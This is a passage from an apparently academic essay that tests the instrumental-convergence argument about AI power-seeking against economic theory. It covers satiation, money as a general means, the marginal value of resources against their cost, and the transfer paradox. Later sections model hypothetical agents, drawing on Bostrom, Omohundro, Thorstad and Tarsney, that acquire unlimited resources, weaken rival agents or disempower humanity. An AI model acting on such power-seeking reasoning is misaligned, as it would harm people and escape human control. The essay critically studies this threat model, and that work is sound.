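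Jacques Drèze and Heinz Müller introduced this kind of equilibrium in *Optimality properties of rationing schemes* (1980), for economies in which prices are fixed. If a government fixes the price of bread, that price can't adjust to make supply equal demand. In their model, as Mas-Colell (1992) describes it in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, people choose within a given budget set and the prices of ration coupons adjust instead. A budget set at fixed positive prices is closed and bounded, so each person has a best point in it. Someone who reaches that point can have coupons left that he doesn't need.

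Mas-Colell's other example is a model by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979), in which people trade chances of getting indivisible things. For example, three students might have to divide one large room and two quiet ones among themselves. Each starts with a one-third chance of the large room and a two-thirds chance of a quiet one. Two want the large room and the third wants a quiet one. Nobody can use more than one room, so the third student is sated once he is certain of a quiet room.

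Suppose a guarantee of the large room costs 2, quiet rooms are free, and each student's starting chances are worth 2/3. The third student takes a quiet room and spends nothing. The other two can each afford a one-third chance of the large room, so with probability one-third nobody gets it. If each of them receives another 1/3 of income, together exactly what the third student left unspent, each can buy a half chance. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) uses an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser that works out the same way, with two agents who each need an extra 1/3. It also notes that an equilibrium with dividends isn't guaranteed to exist.

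Allouch and Le Van object that dividends require a planner to hand them out, which is costly and at odds with the idea of a decentralised market, and they show that a market can often do without them. Economists had already weakened the standard assumption so that people need only be unsated by the amounts they could get through trade. Allouch and Le Van weaken it further by allowing a person to be sated within that range as long as some bundle outside it is at least as good for him. Ben meets this condition if he doesn't mind spare apples, since eleven would suit him as well as three, and in that case an equilibrium did exist. He doesn't meet it if he finds spare apples a nuisance.

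Economists assume non-satiation mostly for convenience, and they can relax it if they accept a more complex theory. The argument about machines relies on it to predict what an agent will do, so its truth matters more there. A proof that markets work even if Ben is sated doesn't show that Ben would acquire more apples.

### From scarce means to "unlimited wants"

Robbins's premise, that means are scarce and have alternative uses, was much weaker than non-satiation. The agent with a satiation point at (3, 2) meets this premise when its wealth is 5, because it must give up some of one good to get more of the other. When its wealth is 7, it no longer meets the premise, like Robbins's imagined creatures with very limited ends.

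Many textbooks now make the stronger claim that human wants are unlimited. Schmidt observes in *The scarcity definition of economics revisited* that Robbins wrote of "alternative uses", while later versions of his definition refer to "unlimited human wants". In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain cites a current textbook by Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors that attributes scarcity to people's "unlimited wants" in a world of limited resources. Unlimited wants would make limited resources scarce, but so would finite wants that exceed those resources.

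The idea is much older than the definition. *Early Evolution of the Assumption of Non-satiation* (Garbo, 2012) traces it from philosophers of the early British Enlightenment through the classical economists to the late nineteenth century. Those philosophers described people as insatiable but also thought people could be deluded about how much pleasure their possessions would bring. Garbo argues that the early economists knew about this delusion and may have kept the assumption of insatiability partly for political and cultural reasons. That is possible, though economists may also leave out a complication just to keep a theory simple.

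Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that human wants are countless and various, "but they are generally limited and capable of being satisfied". He called this limit on each separate want the law of satiable wants, or of diminishing utility, treating the two as the same. In his account, people keep wanting more because progress gives them new wants and a taste for better quality and more choice.

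If a person wants at most six loaves and three bottles of wine, and those are the only goods, then (6, 3) is a satiation point. He would also have a satiation point with a thousand goods if he wanted only a limited amount of each. Marshall's consumer avoids satiation only if new goods keep joining the list, which doesn't fit easily into a model with a fixed list of goods. Pettini (2014), in *Beyond Non-Satiation*, finds a similar view in the early economics of marginal utility, where people satisfy their needs in order and a new need appears whenever they have satisfied the last. Later economists replaced needs with preferences and assumed non-satiation directly.

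An early twentieth-century textbook, *Elementary Principles of Economics*, came close to the modern phrase "unlimited wants". In its chapter *The Law Of Diminishing Utility*, Ely and Wicker wrote that people's wants are innumerable and "considered as a whole, are never satisfied". They immediately added a qualification that the modern phrase leaves out, which is that the desire for any one commodity is limited, as in the story of King Midas and his gold.

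It is not clear who first used the phrase "unlimited wants" to explain scarcity. By 1972 it was familiar enough for the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins to attack it, using hunter-gatherer societies to challenge the picture of people trapped between unlimited wants and insufficient means (Xenos, 2021). O'Boyle (1993), in *On Need, Wants, Resources and Limits*, called unlimited wants the conventional wisdom in economics, and contrasted this with Adam Smith, Marshall and the Paul Samuelson of the 1950s, who had explicitly connected wants with needs. Some writers have since mistakenly attributed the idea to Robbins. Claassen (2009) writes that for Robbins and most economists after him, scarcity comes from "endless wants and limited means". Buechner (2014), in *A comment on scarcity*, complains that Robbins never defined scarcity, which may have made the misreading easier.

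Perhaps few economists believe in non-satiation literally. Bain is a psychologist whose surveys suggest that only a minority of people have unlimited wants. He reports that the editor of an economics journal rejected a paper of his, saying that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain concludes that textbook authors are lying to their students. But an economist can assume non-satiation in a proof, for the amounts that people could actually get, without believing that nobody could ever have enough. The textbooks are harder to defend, because they state unlimited wants as a fact about people.

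Schmidt argues that people's wants for goods are always limited, and that in a market economy only their desire for money is unlimited. Economists often build a similar assumption into their models. The Wisconsin notes describe a common utility function, *a* + *v*(*y*), in which *a* is the money left over for everything else and *y* is the amount of the goods under study. A buyer with this function can have enough of those goods, but he always wants more money. The function doesn't explain why he wants more money. If money is only a means, as Robbins held, his reason must depend on what else he could buy with it.

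## Money as a means to almost any end

Step 4 of the argument is that some means serve nearly every end, and the standard example is money. The consumer theory in the last section assumed this by giving every good a price in the same unit. One sum of wealth could then buy any good, and an agent's best attainable utility at given prices depended only on that sum. The theory did not explain how one resource comes to be so useful, and the explanation affects whether step 4 also holds for an agent that has plenty of energy or metal but nobody to trade with.

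Robbins described money-making as an intermediate stage between a sale and a purchase. Earning money gives someone the means to any end that "purchasable commodities" can help him reach, but only to those ends. Only the miser, whom Robbins called a "psychological monstrosity", wants to pile up money without limit. As a first approximation, economists of the time assumed that people want to hold a fixed amount of purchasing power and pass the rest on. If prices doubled, a man who used to keep £50 in the house would want to keep £100 to have the same purchasing power.

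Robbins also thought that the total amount of money makes no difference to a society, apart from the effects of the change itself. If everyone woke up with twice as much money and no more goods to buy, prices would roughly double and nobody would be better off, whereas twice as much firewood would make people warmer. Extra money helps an individual because it gives him a larger claim on what other people have.

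### What money can't buy

In a footnote, Robbins refers readers to three pages of Wicksteed's *The Common Sense of Political Economy*. They come at the end of a discussion of the "circle of exchange", Wicksteed's term for everything that people can transfer to one another, or do for one another, on known terms. The circle includes potatoes, concert seats and the right to collect interest from the government. Wicksteed often uses "money" as shorthand for command of all these things.

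Wicksteed argues that money never directly buys anything we ultimately want, yet we can't get any of those things without it. People buy food for the pleasure or strength they expect from it, but they sometimes get indigestion instead. Nobody can buy friendship or a happy marriage either, but couples put off marrying for years because they can't afford to. Wicksteed cites Dickens's Doctor Marigold, who thought that many couples who live peaceably in a house would go straight to the divorce court if they lived in a cart. Even a saint or a poet must have eaten fairly recently. Wicksteed therefore calls the things that money commands "strictly necessary to the realisation on earth of any programme whatsoever".

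This is a very strong version of step 4. But Wicksteed was writing about people, who all have to eat, and he claimed only that they need some exchangeable things. He warned against concluding that they always need more. Because the first few loaves are urgent, people come to think that getting money is always urgent, although each addition to their stock matters less than the one before. Beyond some point, a person who keeps earning gives up more in friendship and leisure than the money is worth to him, which Wicksteed called "extremely bad husbandry".

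### Ends not yet chosen

In chapter VII of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek agreed with Robbins that only the miser has a purely economic end. He wrote that the misleadingly named "economic motive" is "the desire for general opportunity, the desire for power to achieve unspecified ends". He was arguing against socialists who wanted to replace money rewards with public honours, better housing, opportunities to travel and the like. People paid in money can choose what form their reward takes, but whoever gives out these other rewards makes that choice for them. Hayek also argued that an authority directing all economic activity would control the means to all our ends, and would have to decide which ends we could pursue. His description of money doesn't depend on the rest of his case against planning.

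Money also lets its owner choose how to bear a loss. A man who loses £50 can give up whatever matters least to him, perhaps a dinner out. If he loses his spectacles and can't replace them, he can't read, even if he would rather have given up the dinner. Hayek thought this was why people talk of "merely" economic losses.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of money*, reached a similar view by thinking about tools. Firewood is gone once it has been used, but an axe remains, and its owner may find uses for it that he never foresaw. Simmel considered money the purest kind of tool, because it is tied to no particular purpose and has the greatest possible number of unpredictable uses. He inferred that a sum of money is worth more than any one thing it could buy, since its owner also has the choice of everything else. The owner can also choose when to spend it, whereas fresh fish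 won't keep until tomorrow and furs are of little use before winter.

Money has the extra value Simmel describes only if its owner is unsure what he will need. Suppose a traveller is going somewhere that is equally likely to be cold or hot. A coat is worth 10 to him in the cold, a sunshade is worth 10 in the heat, and each is otherwise worth nothing, so each has an expected utility of 5. Enough money to buy either one on arrival has an expected utility of 10. If he knows that it will be cold, the coat also has an expected utility of 10, and the money has no advantage.

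The traveller's goal is always to be comfortable, and he is unsure only about what that will require. So even an agent with a single unchanging goal can have a reason to prefer general means to specific ones, though it has less reason the better it can predict its needs.

### How the means becomes an end

Wicksteed ends his discussion with Aristotle's remark that only a man with no defined ends wants to accumulate means indefinitely. Aristotle's reason was that a tool must be of limited size to be useful. In the *Politics*, he describes true wealth as a set of tools for running a household or a city, and the good life they serve limits how many are needed. Aristotle thought that people who nevertheless accumulate money without end were intent on living but not on living well, and that because their desires had no limit, they wanted unlimited means of satisfying them.

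This reasoning works better for hammers than for money. A hammer's job determines how big it should be, but if Simmel is right that nobody can predict the uses of money, no single use determines how much a person should have. Someone saving for an old age of unknown length has definite ends and still can't name a sum that would certainly be enough. But each addition to his savings protects him less than the one before, so he has a reason to stop somewhere.

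John Stuart Mill explained the love of money differently in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But it helps people satisfy so many other desires that they come to associate it with happiness, and then want it as a part of their happiness. Their desire to possess money can keep growing while their desire for the things it would buy fades. Mill thought the love of money was one of the strongest forces in human life, whereas Robbins considered the miser an oddity.

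If Mill is right, the miser has acquired a new final goal, and we can no longer explain his saving as a means to something else. Someone who only watched him make deposits couldn't tell whether he was saving for a purpose or had come to value money for itself. Mill's explanation is also about human psychology, and it doesn't apply to an agent that maximises a fixed utility function. Such an agent's final goals don't change, so it doesn't come to value its means for themselves, however often it uses them.

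### How a good becomes money

Everything so far depends on other people accepting money for what they have. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Menger asked why they should. A farmer gives up a useful cow for metal disks that he can't eat or plough with. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had attributed this to law or general agreement. Menger objected that such an important decision would have left some historical record, but that no reliable record existed.

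His own explanation begins with the difficulty of barter. Suppose a potter wants a farmer's grain, the farmer wants a smith's plough, and the smith wants the potter's jars. If they trade only in pairs, and only for things they mean to use, none of them gets anything. The potter can solve the problem by trading his jars to the smith for a plough he doesn't want, then trading the plough to the farmer for grain.

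In this example the potter knows who wants the plough. Usually a trader doesn't know, so he does best to accept something that many people want. Menger called goods more or less "saleable" according to how easily their owner can sell them, whenever he likes, at close to the going price. Someone who has to sell corn at short notice in an organised market loses at most a few pence on the whole sum, while someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may get very little. A trader with goods like these does well to exchange them for something more saleable, even if he has no use for it himself, because that brings him closer to what he wants.

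A few shrewd traders notice this first and others copy them. As more people accept the most saleable good to trade it on, it becomes more saleable, which gives everyone else a better reason to accept it. Eventually its owner can be certain of getting anything in the market, where before he only had a good chance. Menger concluded that money began as a social institution, not a creation of the state, although states later improved it by minting coins of reliable weight.

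According to Menger, how saleable a good is depends partly on how many people want it, how much they can pay, how easily it divides into small amounts, how well it keeps, and what it costs to carry. Gold and silver do well on all of these. Menger also included the political and social limits on exchanging the good. His list and his account of the market suggest three conditions for a general means: other people must accept it, its owner must be able to store and divide it, and many kinds of goods must be for sale. Money serves few ends in a village shop that sells only candles.

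Menger's history is open to doubt. *On social currencies and human economies* dismisses the story that money grew out of barter as a myth, because nobody has ever found an economy based on barter of the "twenty chickens for that cow" kind. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia and Egypt, people seem to have used money mainly as a unit for recording credit, and much less as a means of exchange. If so, Menger was wrong about how money began, but he may still be right about why people accept it now, since his list of what makes goods easy to sell doesn't depend on the history.

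If money began as credit, it would depend even more on other people, because a debt is worth only what the debtor will pay. Simmel thought that even metal coins are a claim on the community. He quotes the inscription on Maltese coins, *non aes sed fides*, "not bronze but trust". People must trust the coin, since few can test its metal, and they must trust that others will take it later at the same value. The signs of a trustworthy coin vary from place to place. In some parts of Africa, he reports, people accepted an Austrian silver coin, the Maria Theresa thaler, only if it was white and clean, and in others only if it was greasy and dirty. The holder of a coin can't force anyone to sell to him, as people discover when sellers boycott them.

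### The Tiv and their separate kinds of wealth

Palomar College, in an online introduction to economic anthropology, calls money "general purpose" if it buys anything for sale, and "special purpose" if it buys only certain things. In *The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy* (1959), the anthropologist Paul Bohannan doubted that much of Africa had money before European contact. His best-known evidence came from the Tiv, a farming people in Nigeria. He argued that before British rule their wealth fell into three ranked "spheres of exchange", and that people normally exchanged things only within a sphere.

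Röschenthaler (2010) describes the spheres in *Tauschsphären*. The lowest contained food, tools, pots, chickens and goats, which people, mainly women, sold in the marketplace. The second contained cattle, horses, slaves, ritual offices, white cloth and brass rods. Cloth and rods served as money within this sphere, but people did not sell its most valuable goods in the marketplace. Igbo traders once tried to sell two horses in a marketplace, and this seemed so strange that nobody bought them. The highest sphere consisted of rights over women and their children, and the heads of families exchanged daughters with one another for marriage.

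People could sometimes move wealth between spheres. A man who turned food into brass rods, and rods into a marriage, gained prestige. Converting wealth the other way was shameful, and a man who needed food would ask his relatives for help before he sold a cow. The anthropologist Keith Hart also points out practical obstacles in an article excerpted in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010). Food rots and is bulky for its value, so a man would need a great many peas to buy a slave, to use Hart's example. Prestige goods keep well and are valuable for their size.

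The single budget of the last section, *p*·*x* ≤ *w*, assumes general-purpose money. If wealth can't cross between two spheres, a person has two budgets and must keep within both:

*p*₁·*x*₁ ≤ *w*₁ and *p*₂·*x*₂ ≤ *w*₂.

Suppose a man has food worth 30 and brass rods worth 20, and wants a cow that costs 25 in rods. If both kinds of wealth were money, he could buy the cow and have 25 left for food. If he can't exchange food for rods, he can't buy the cow, however much food he has. If he can exchange food for rods at half its value, he can trade 10 of food for 5 of rods, buy the cow, and keep 20 of food. So if wealth were divided into strict spheres with no exchange between them, more wealth in one sphere wouldn't help with ends in another, and an observer who expected everyone to pursue "wealth" would have to specify which kind.

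Bohannan thought colonial money destroyed this system because anyone could now sell food in small amounts, save the proceeds, buy prestige goods and marry, whatever the elders thought. Critics have questioned the cause and extent of the change. Maurice Bloch and Jonathan Parry, whose argument Röschenthaler summarises, replied that wage labour and the wealth it brought gave young men their independence, and that money in itself did not dissolve the spheres. In the 1950s, the Tiv still would not sell land for money, though land was becoming scarce. The British had banned exchange marriage, but the Tiv writer Akiga reported that families continued it by presenting each exchange as two separate marriages with gifts. On his account, the Tiv fitted money into their own customs.

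Other critics asked who benefited from the barriers. Marxist anthropologists argued that elders who controlled marriage could keep younger men working for them. Mary Douglas and Baron Isherwood compared the Tiv with the Lele of Central Africa, whose elders insisted on marriage payments in goods. Young men could earn colonial money and the elders could not, so the elders would have lost control over marriage if they had accepted it. If this is right, even a good that is easy to store, divide and carry can be useless for buying something important if a few powerful people refuse to accept it.

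Some anthropologists argued, as economists might, that the Tiv who converted food into prestige goods were simply maximising their gains. One of them denied that separate spheres existed. *Wealth in People, Wealth in Things* adds the historical objection that Africans made and imported so many kinds of goods, in such growing quantities, that a fixed set of spheres is implausible. These objections make it unlikely that the Tiv had the strict separate budgets in the equations. Conversion at a cost seems closer to what people did, and Bohannan's account allows for it.

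Market economies also have barriers to exchange. Hart observes that a British person would think you crazy if you asked how many oranges buy an education at Eton. People pay for that education with money, but a street trader won't get his son into Eton however many oranges he sells. Röschenthaler mentions academic titles, which are not supposed to be for sale, and imagines a customer who brings a car dealer a sack of one-cent coins, which are legal money but which the dealer would have to count.

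### Energy and matter without a market

Two of the three conditions depend on other agents, because someone else must accept the money and someone else must have goods to sell. Storage and division depend on other agents only in part. Gold keeps by itself and a goldsmith can cut it up, but a bank balance lasts only as long as the bank and the laws that protect it. In Defoe's novel, Robinson Crusoe finds coins on the wreck, calls them useless, and on second thoughts takes them. They might be worth something if a ship came, but until then another sack of barley would be more useful to him.

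Energy, unlike money, is useful even when no one else will accept it. Every physical process an agent could want to carry out uses some energy, so a version of Wicksteed's claim applies even to agents that never eat. But an agent with no one to trade with has to convert what it has into what it needs by itself. Simmel compared money with a dynamo, which turns the power of wind or water into another form. Someone with a tank of diesel and only electric motors can sell the diesel and buy electricity if he has neighbours, but otherwise he needs a generator.

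Matter is less general. An agent can make rails, ploughs and bridges from iron, but it can't make copper from iron by any ordinary process. In a market it could sell the iron and buy copper. On its own it can use the iron only for things it knows how to make from iron. The uses of matter then depend on the agent's technology rather than on what others sell, so a clever agent may find matter useful for far more ends than a stupid one would. Storage is mostly a physical problem, since iron rusts and batteries run down whether or not anyone else exists. An agent with neighbours must also stop them from taking its stock, but the stock would be useful without them.

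In a large market, money serves more ends than energy or iron, but it is useless without a market. Omohundro's chess robot could buy chess books only because people write, print and sell them. If it were alone with a power station, it could run its processors for longer, and build better ones if it had the materials and skill, but it couldn't use money to hire a tutor.

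## How much an agent will acquire: marginal value against cost

A faster processor benefited the chess robot only if it led to more extra wins than the robot gave up by stopping to earn the money. That was a single purchase, but an agent can get most resources in many units. Step 5 of the argument, the claim that acquiring resources is worth the cost, may be true of the first unit but not of the hundredth.

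### What one more unit is worth

Take an agent with a fixed income *I*, which it spends on two goods at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂. Autor, in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for economics students at MIT, finds the agent's best choice by writing

*L* = *U*(*x*, *y*) + λ(*I* − *p*₁*x* − *p*₂*y*)

and looking for the point where small changes in *x*, *y* and λ no longer change *L*. The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, puts a price in utility on each dollar the agent spends. At the best choice it equals the extra utility the agent could get from one more dollar of income. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget, and it measures the marginal value of resources.

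In Autor's example, utility is ¼ ln *x* + ¾ ln *y*, the prices are 1 and 2, and income is 12. The agent buys 3 of the first good and 4.5 of the second, and λ is 1/12. With an income of 24, it would buy twice as much of each, and λ would be 1/24.

At the best choice, the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility, λ, which here is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent instead divided its money equally and bought 6 of the first good and 3 of the second, the last dollar spent on the first would add only about 0.04, while another dollar spent on the second would add about 0.125. The agent would gain by moving money from the first good to the second until the two figures were equal. The figures may not match exactly if goods come only in whole units, and the agent buys none of a good if even the first dollar spent on it adds less than λ.

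The same rule applies to any resource an agent can divide, such as hours or computing power, and Omohundro later applied it to the parts of a machine. But the rule is for using what the agent already has and doesn't determine how much it should acquire.

Doubling every number in a utility function doubles λ but doesn't change the agent's choices. So a large λ doesn't by itself show that an agent will put much effort into getting resources. To determine that, we have to compare λ with the cost of getting them, measured on the same scale.

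Zero is the one value of λ that means the same thing on every scale. The agent in an earlier example had a satiation point at (3, 2), a bundle that cost 7. With wealth *w* below 7, its best attainable utility is −(7 − *w*)²/5, so one more unit of wealth is worth about 2(7 − *w*)/5. That is 1 when wealth is 4.5 and 0.4 when wealth is 6. From 7 upwards it is 0, because the agent already has what it wants and the budget no longer constrains it.

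Mathematicians call the general condition complementary slackness. Either the agent spends its whole budget or λ is zero. The online tutorial *Mathematical methods for economic theory* points out that both can be true at once. When our agent's wealth is exactly 7, it spends everything it has, and more wealth would still be worth nothing to it.

### Adding the cost

So far we have taken the agent's income as given. Now suppose it starts with nothing and can acquire *R* units of some resource. Let *V*(*R*) be the value of having them and *C*(*R*) the cost of getting them, both measured in the agent's utility. If each unit is more costly and no more valuable than the one before, the agent should keep acquiring units until the next one would cost as much as the value it adds.

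Here is an illustration with invented figures. Getting *R* units costs *R*²/200, so the next unit costs about *R*/100. Four agents face this cost:

- A hoarder values every unit at 1, however many it has.
- A researcher gets a value of 20 ln(1 + *R*), so each unit helps less than the last.
- A builder values each unit at 1 up to 20 units, which is all that its bridge needs.
- A sunbather, like the creature that only wanted to lie on its beach, has no use for any.

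The hoarder stops at 100 units, where *R*/100 reaches 1. The researcher stops at about 44, where *R*/100 equals 20/(1 + *R*). The builder stops at 20, although another unit would cost it only about 0.2, and the sunbather acquires nothing. If the cost of acquisition falls to a tenth, we can repeat the calculation with *R*/1,000 as the cost of the next unit.

| Agent | Stops at (cost *R*²/200) | Stops at (cost *R*²/2,000) |
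|---|---|---|
| Hoarder | 100 | 1,000 |
| Researcher | about 44 | about 141 |
| Builder | 20 | 20 |
| Sunbather | 0 | 0 |

The researcher could use more than 44 units. Increasing its holdings to 100 units would raise their value from about 76 to 92, but would also raise the cost from about 10 to 50, leaving the researcher worse off. Resources are useful to three of these four agents, but we could not predict from that alone whether an agent will acquire 20 units or 1,000.

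Suppose an agent must pay a fixed cost of 60 to begin, perhaps for a mine, on top of the original cost of each unit. The fixed cost doesn't change how many units an agent would acquire once it began, but it may keep the agent from beginning. The hoarder would have gained 50 from its 100 units, so it now acquires nothing. The researcher would have gained about 66 from its 44 units, so it still goes ahead.

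Bostrom's main example has a cost of this kind. He expects advanced technology to make self-reproducing space probes possible, so that an agent could colonise much of the observable universe with one successful launch. Bostrom also considers whether an agent that cares less about the distant future would eventually stop launching probes. If it discounts the future at a constant rate, both the resources it would gain in a hundred million years and those it would spend on a probe then are worth almost nothing to it today. The discount shrinks both in the same proportion, so it gives the agent no reason to stop later if launching is worthwhile now. Impatience is more likely to prevent the first launch, since the agent spends resources on a probe before it gets any back.

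### What counts as a cost

If we left out costs, we could make it true by definition that resources are useful. Gallow makes this objection about power in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is obvious but uninteresting that more of it is worth having.

For an agent that cares about others, harming them is part of the cost, as in the example of the bank robbery. Suppose the hoarder counts the harm from each unit it acquires as 0.5. The next unit is now worth 0.5 on balance, and the hoarder stops at 50. If it counted the harm as 0.45, it would stop at 55, and if it ignored the harm, it would continue to 100. If it counted the harm as 1 or more, it would acquire nothing, however easy acquisition became. Better technology can make mining or space travel cheaper, but it doesn't by itself reduce a cost that comes from the agent's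 own ends.

This bears on how badly a machine's goals must go wrong before it seeks power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad observes that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already be misaligned, because its goals would not quite match what people want, but this would be far too little to make it disempower humanity. He says an agent might go that far if it gave much too little weight to human disempowerment, or if it valued some other goal so highly that what it could achieve outweighed the harm. The hoarder that ignores harm in the example illustrates the first case. In the second case, the hoarder might count the harm in full as 0.5 but value each unit at 10, and it would then continue to 950.

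Thorstad doubts that the known ways in which training goes wrong would produce errors this large. The example doesn't settle that, but it shows that a small error in an agent's values need not greatly change how much it takes. A small error can matter a lot when the harm almost exactly balances the value and the cost of acquisition is very low. With harm counted as 1 and a cost of *R*²/2,000,000, the hoarder takes nothing, but if it counted the harm as 0.99, it would take 10,000 units.

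Risk is a cost too. Suppose that an agent can keep its present position, worth *A*, or try for a more powerful one, worth *B*. With probability *p* the attempt fails and leaves it with something worse than either, worth *D*. Trying has the higher expected utility if

*p* < (*B* − *A*)/(*B* − *D*).

If *B* is 0.9 and *D* is 0, an agent whose present position is worth 0.6 should accept any risk below one in three, while one whose position is worth 0.89 should accept only a risk of about 1%. Tarsney uses a choice of this form to show that an agent will run some risk to reach a position that would let it do better whatever its goals, though the risk may have to be tiny. He concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless seeking it was very costly or they could already expect to do very well without it.

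### Thirty-two paperclips

The builder stopped at 20 units because it knew when its bridge was finished. An agent that isn't sure it has met its goal may have a use for more. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but another test still adds something as long as the agent isn't completely certain. Bostrom concludes that even this agent could pursue unlimited resources, provided there was "no relevant cost" in doing so.

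A calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that success is worth 1, the chance of failure starts at one half, and each backup halves it. The first backup raises the chance of success by 1/4 and the second by 1/8. If backups cost 0.01 each, the agent buys five. The fifth adds 1/64, or about 0.016, but a sixth would add less than 0.008, so the agent accepts the remaining 1.6% chance of failure. If backups cost one millionth each, it buys 18, because the nineteenth would add slightly less than a millionth. It would keep buying indefinitely only if backups cost nothing.

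The agent buys one more backup each time the price halves, so a price ten thousand times lower leads to only 13 more backups. The price would have to fall below about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for the agent to buy a hundred.

These modest numbers depend on each backup halving the risk. Suppose instead that the chance of failure falls slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The agent would buy eight backups if each cost 0.01, and 998 if each cost one millionth. An agent with a very limited goal might therefore use a great deal if its doubts are hard to remove. Bostrom seems right that a bounded goal does not guarantee bounded acquisition, but the amount depends on both the cost of each backup and how quickly the agent's doubts shrink.

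The cost also seems unlikely to be exactly zero. An agent with no other goals gives up nothing it values when it uses spare energy on a test, but fetching more material might provoke somebody, or a clumsy test might bend a paperclip. If each backup has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the whole project, the effect is the same as a cost of one millionth, and the agent again stops at 18. An agent that cares about very small risks of failure must also count the ones its own precautions create.

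The same reasoning can favour acquisition, since doing nothing may be risky too. If someone is likely to steal the paperclips, building a fence may remove more risk than it creates. Gallow finds that even agents whose desires are selected at random would be biased towards choices that leave less up to chance. This supports Bostrom's assumption that certainty is worth something to agents in general, but we can't infer from the bias alone how much they would give up for it.

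### Gifts and harvests that make their owner poorer

The proof that a larger budget can't make an agent worse off assumed fixed prices. But getting richer can change prices, and then a gift can leave the recipient worse off.

Kang and Rasmusen (2016), in *The Transfer Paradox*, construct an example with three countries that trade apples and butter. Each country wants the two goods in a fixed ratio:

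- The donor has 100 apples and wants one apple with each unit of butter.
- The recipient has 100 units of butter and wants two apples with each.
- A third country has 100 apples and wants four apples with each unit of butter.

At first a unit of butter costs two apples. The recipient sells half its butter and ends up with 100 apples and 50 butter. Then the donor gives it 20 apples. At the old price, the donor's demand for butter falls from about 33 to 27, while the recipient's rises only from 50 to 55, so some butter is left unsold and the price falls. This makes the recipient poorer, since it sells butter. The third country gains from cheaper butter but spends most of its gain on apples, so the price of butter has to fall further, to one apple. The recipient now has 80 apples and 40 butter, less of both than before the gift, while the donor has 40 of each, up from about 33.

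The recipient should have refused the apples. Accepting them and burning them wouldn't help, because apples would then be scarcer and butter even cheaper. With the same figures, the price of butter would fall to about 0.18 apples, and the recipient would end up with roughly 16 apples and 8 butter.

The economists John Maynard Keynes and Bertil Ohlin introduced the problem of transfers in 1929, when they argued about Germany's reparations after the First World War. Kang and Rasmusen credit Wassily Leontief with the first rigorous example of the transfer paradox, in 1936. With only two countries, the paradox requires unusual conditions, such as an unstable equilibrium, which a small change in price would upset. Balasko (2014), in *The transfer problem*, works out the exact condition for two consumers and any number of goods. With three countries, the paradox can occur at a stable equilibrium.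 Kamei (2021), in *Transfer Paradox in a General Equilibrium Economy*, tested a three-person version in the laboratory and found that the transfer changed the market price and donors benefited, as the theory predicts.

A country can also harm itself by producing more. Suppose it exports 100 tonnes of coffee at a price of 10, for an income of 1,000. A better harvest gives it 120 tonnes, but foreigners want little more coffee, so the price falls to 8. Its income falls to 960, and it can import less than before. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when growth has this effect. It is more likely when a country makes few of the goods it imports and can't easily replace them. It also requires either that foreign demand responds too weakly to the lower price, as in the coffee example, or that growth in the export industry reduces the country's output of the goods it imports, for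 instance by drawing workers away. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) describes Bhagwati's case as a developing country expanding its traditional exports when world demand is unfavourable.

These results don't apply to all agents. A single coffee farmer sells too little to affect the price, so a better harvest makes him richer. The country suffers because thousands of farmers have better harvests at once and nobody limits the total. If one agent owned all the coffee, it could sell 100 tonnes and leave the rest on the bushes. Similarly, Kang and Rasmusen cite a proof by Bhagwati, Brecher and Hatta that the transfer paradox disappears if countries set the best tariffs they can against one another. Prices also don't affect an agent that uses its energy and iron itself, like Crusoe on his island.

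### Becoming a target

Resources can also harm their holder by attracting other agents, as the hermit's inheritance attracted burglars. Return to the hoarder, and suppose that it can now acquire units without any effort, but that other agents may take everything it has. If it holds *R* units, the chance of this is *R*/200. The amount it can expect to keep is

*R* × (1 − *R*/200) = *R* − *R*²/200,

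which is exactly what the hoarder gained in the earlier example, when acquiring *R* units cost *R*²/200. It again does best with 100 units, at which point it has an even chance of losing everything. But this time the danger comes from holding the resource, so the hoarder can have too much. If someone gave it 150 units, it could expect to keep only 37.5. By giving 50 away it would raise that to 50.

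Not all power creates this kind of conflict. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they would accept anything one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. One agent can then be sure of its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it, so an agent that seeks power has some reason to weaken them.

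Other agents may want a hoarder's resources or fear what it could do with them. Bostrom makes both points about people, who could threaten a powerful machine and are made of matter it could use. The same reasoning applies to a machine with powerful neighbours.

An agent that hoards resources could spend some of them on walls and guards, which Bostrom includes among the uses of extra resources. If these defences deter more attackers than the stock attracts, a larger stock is safer, which gives the agent another reason to acquire more. Otherwise, it may do better to keep its stock small. Bostrom grants that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody yet fully understands.

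## How Omohundro and Bostrom applied the economic picture to machines

Omohundro took his model of a machine directly from economics. In 2007 he was running a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build software able to redesign itself, and he wanted to know how such software would behave after many rounds of redesign. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that the software, however it started out, would converge on the kind of agent John von Neumann had described in his work on microeconomics. He presented the argument in two talks that autumn and turned to the dangers of such software in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in November and published in 2008. Bostrom's 2012 paper builds on both papers.

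### Why waste would make a machine rational

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of choice in 1944. It covered gambles with known odds, such as roulette. Later theorists extended it to gambles like horse races, where people disagree about the odds. They all began with axioms about preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility.

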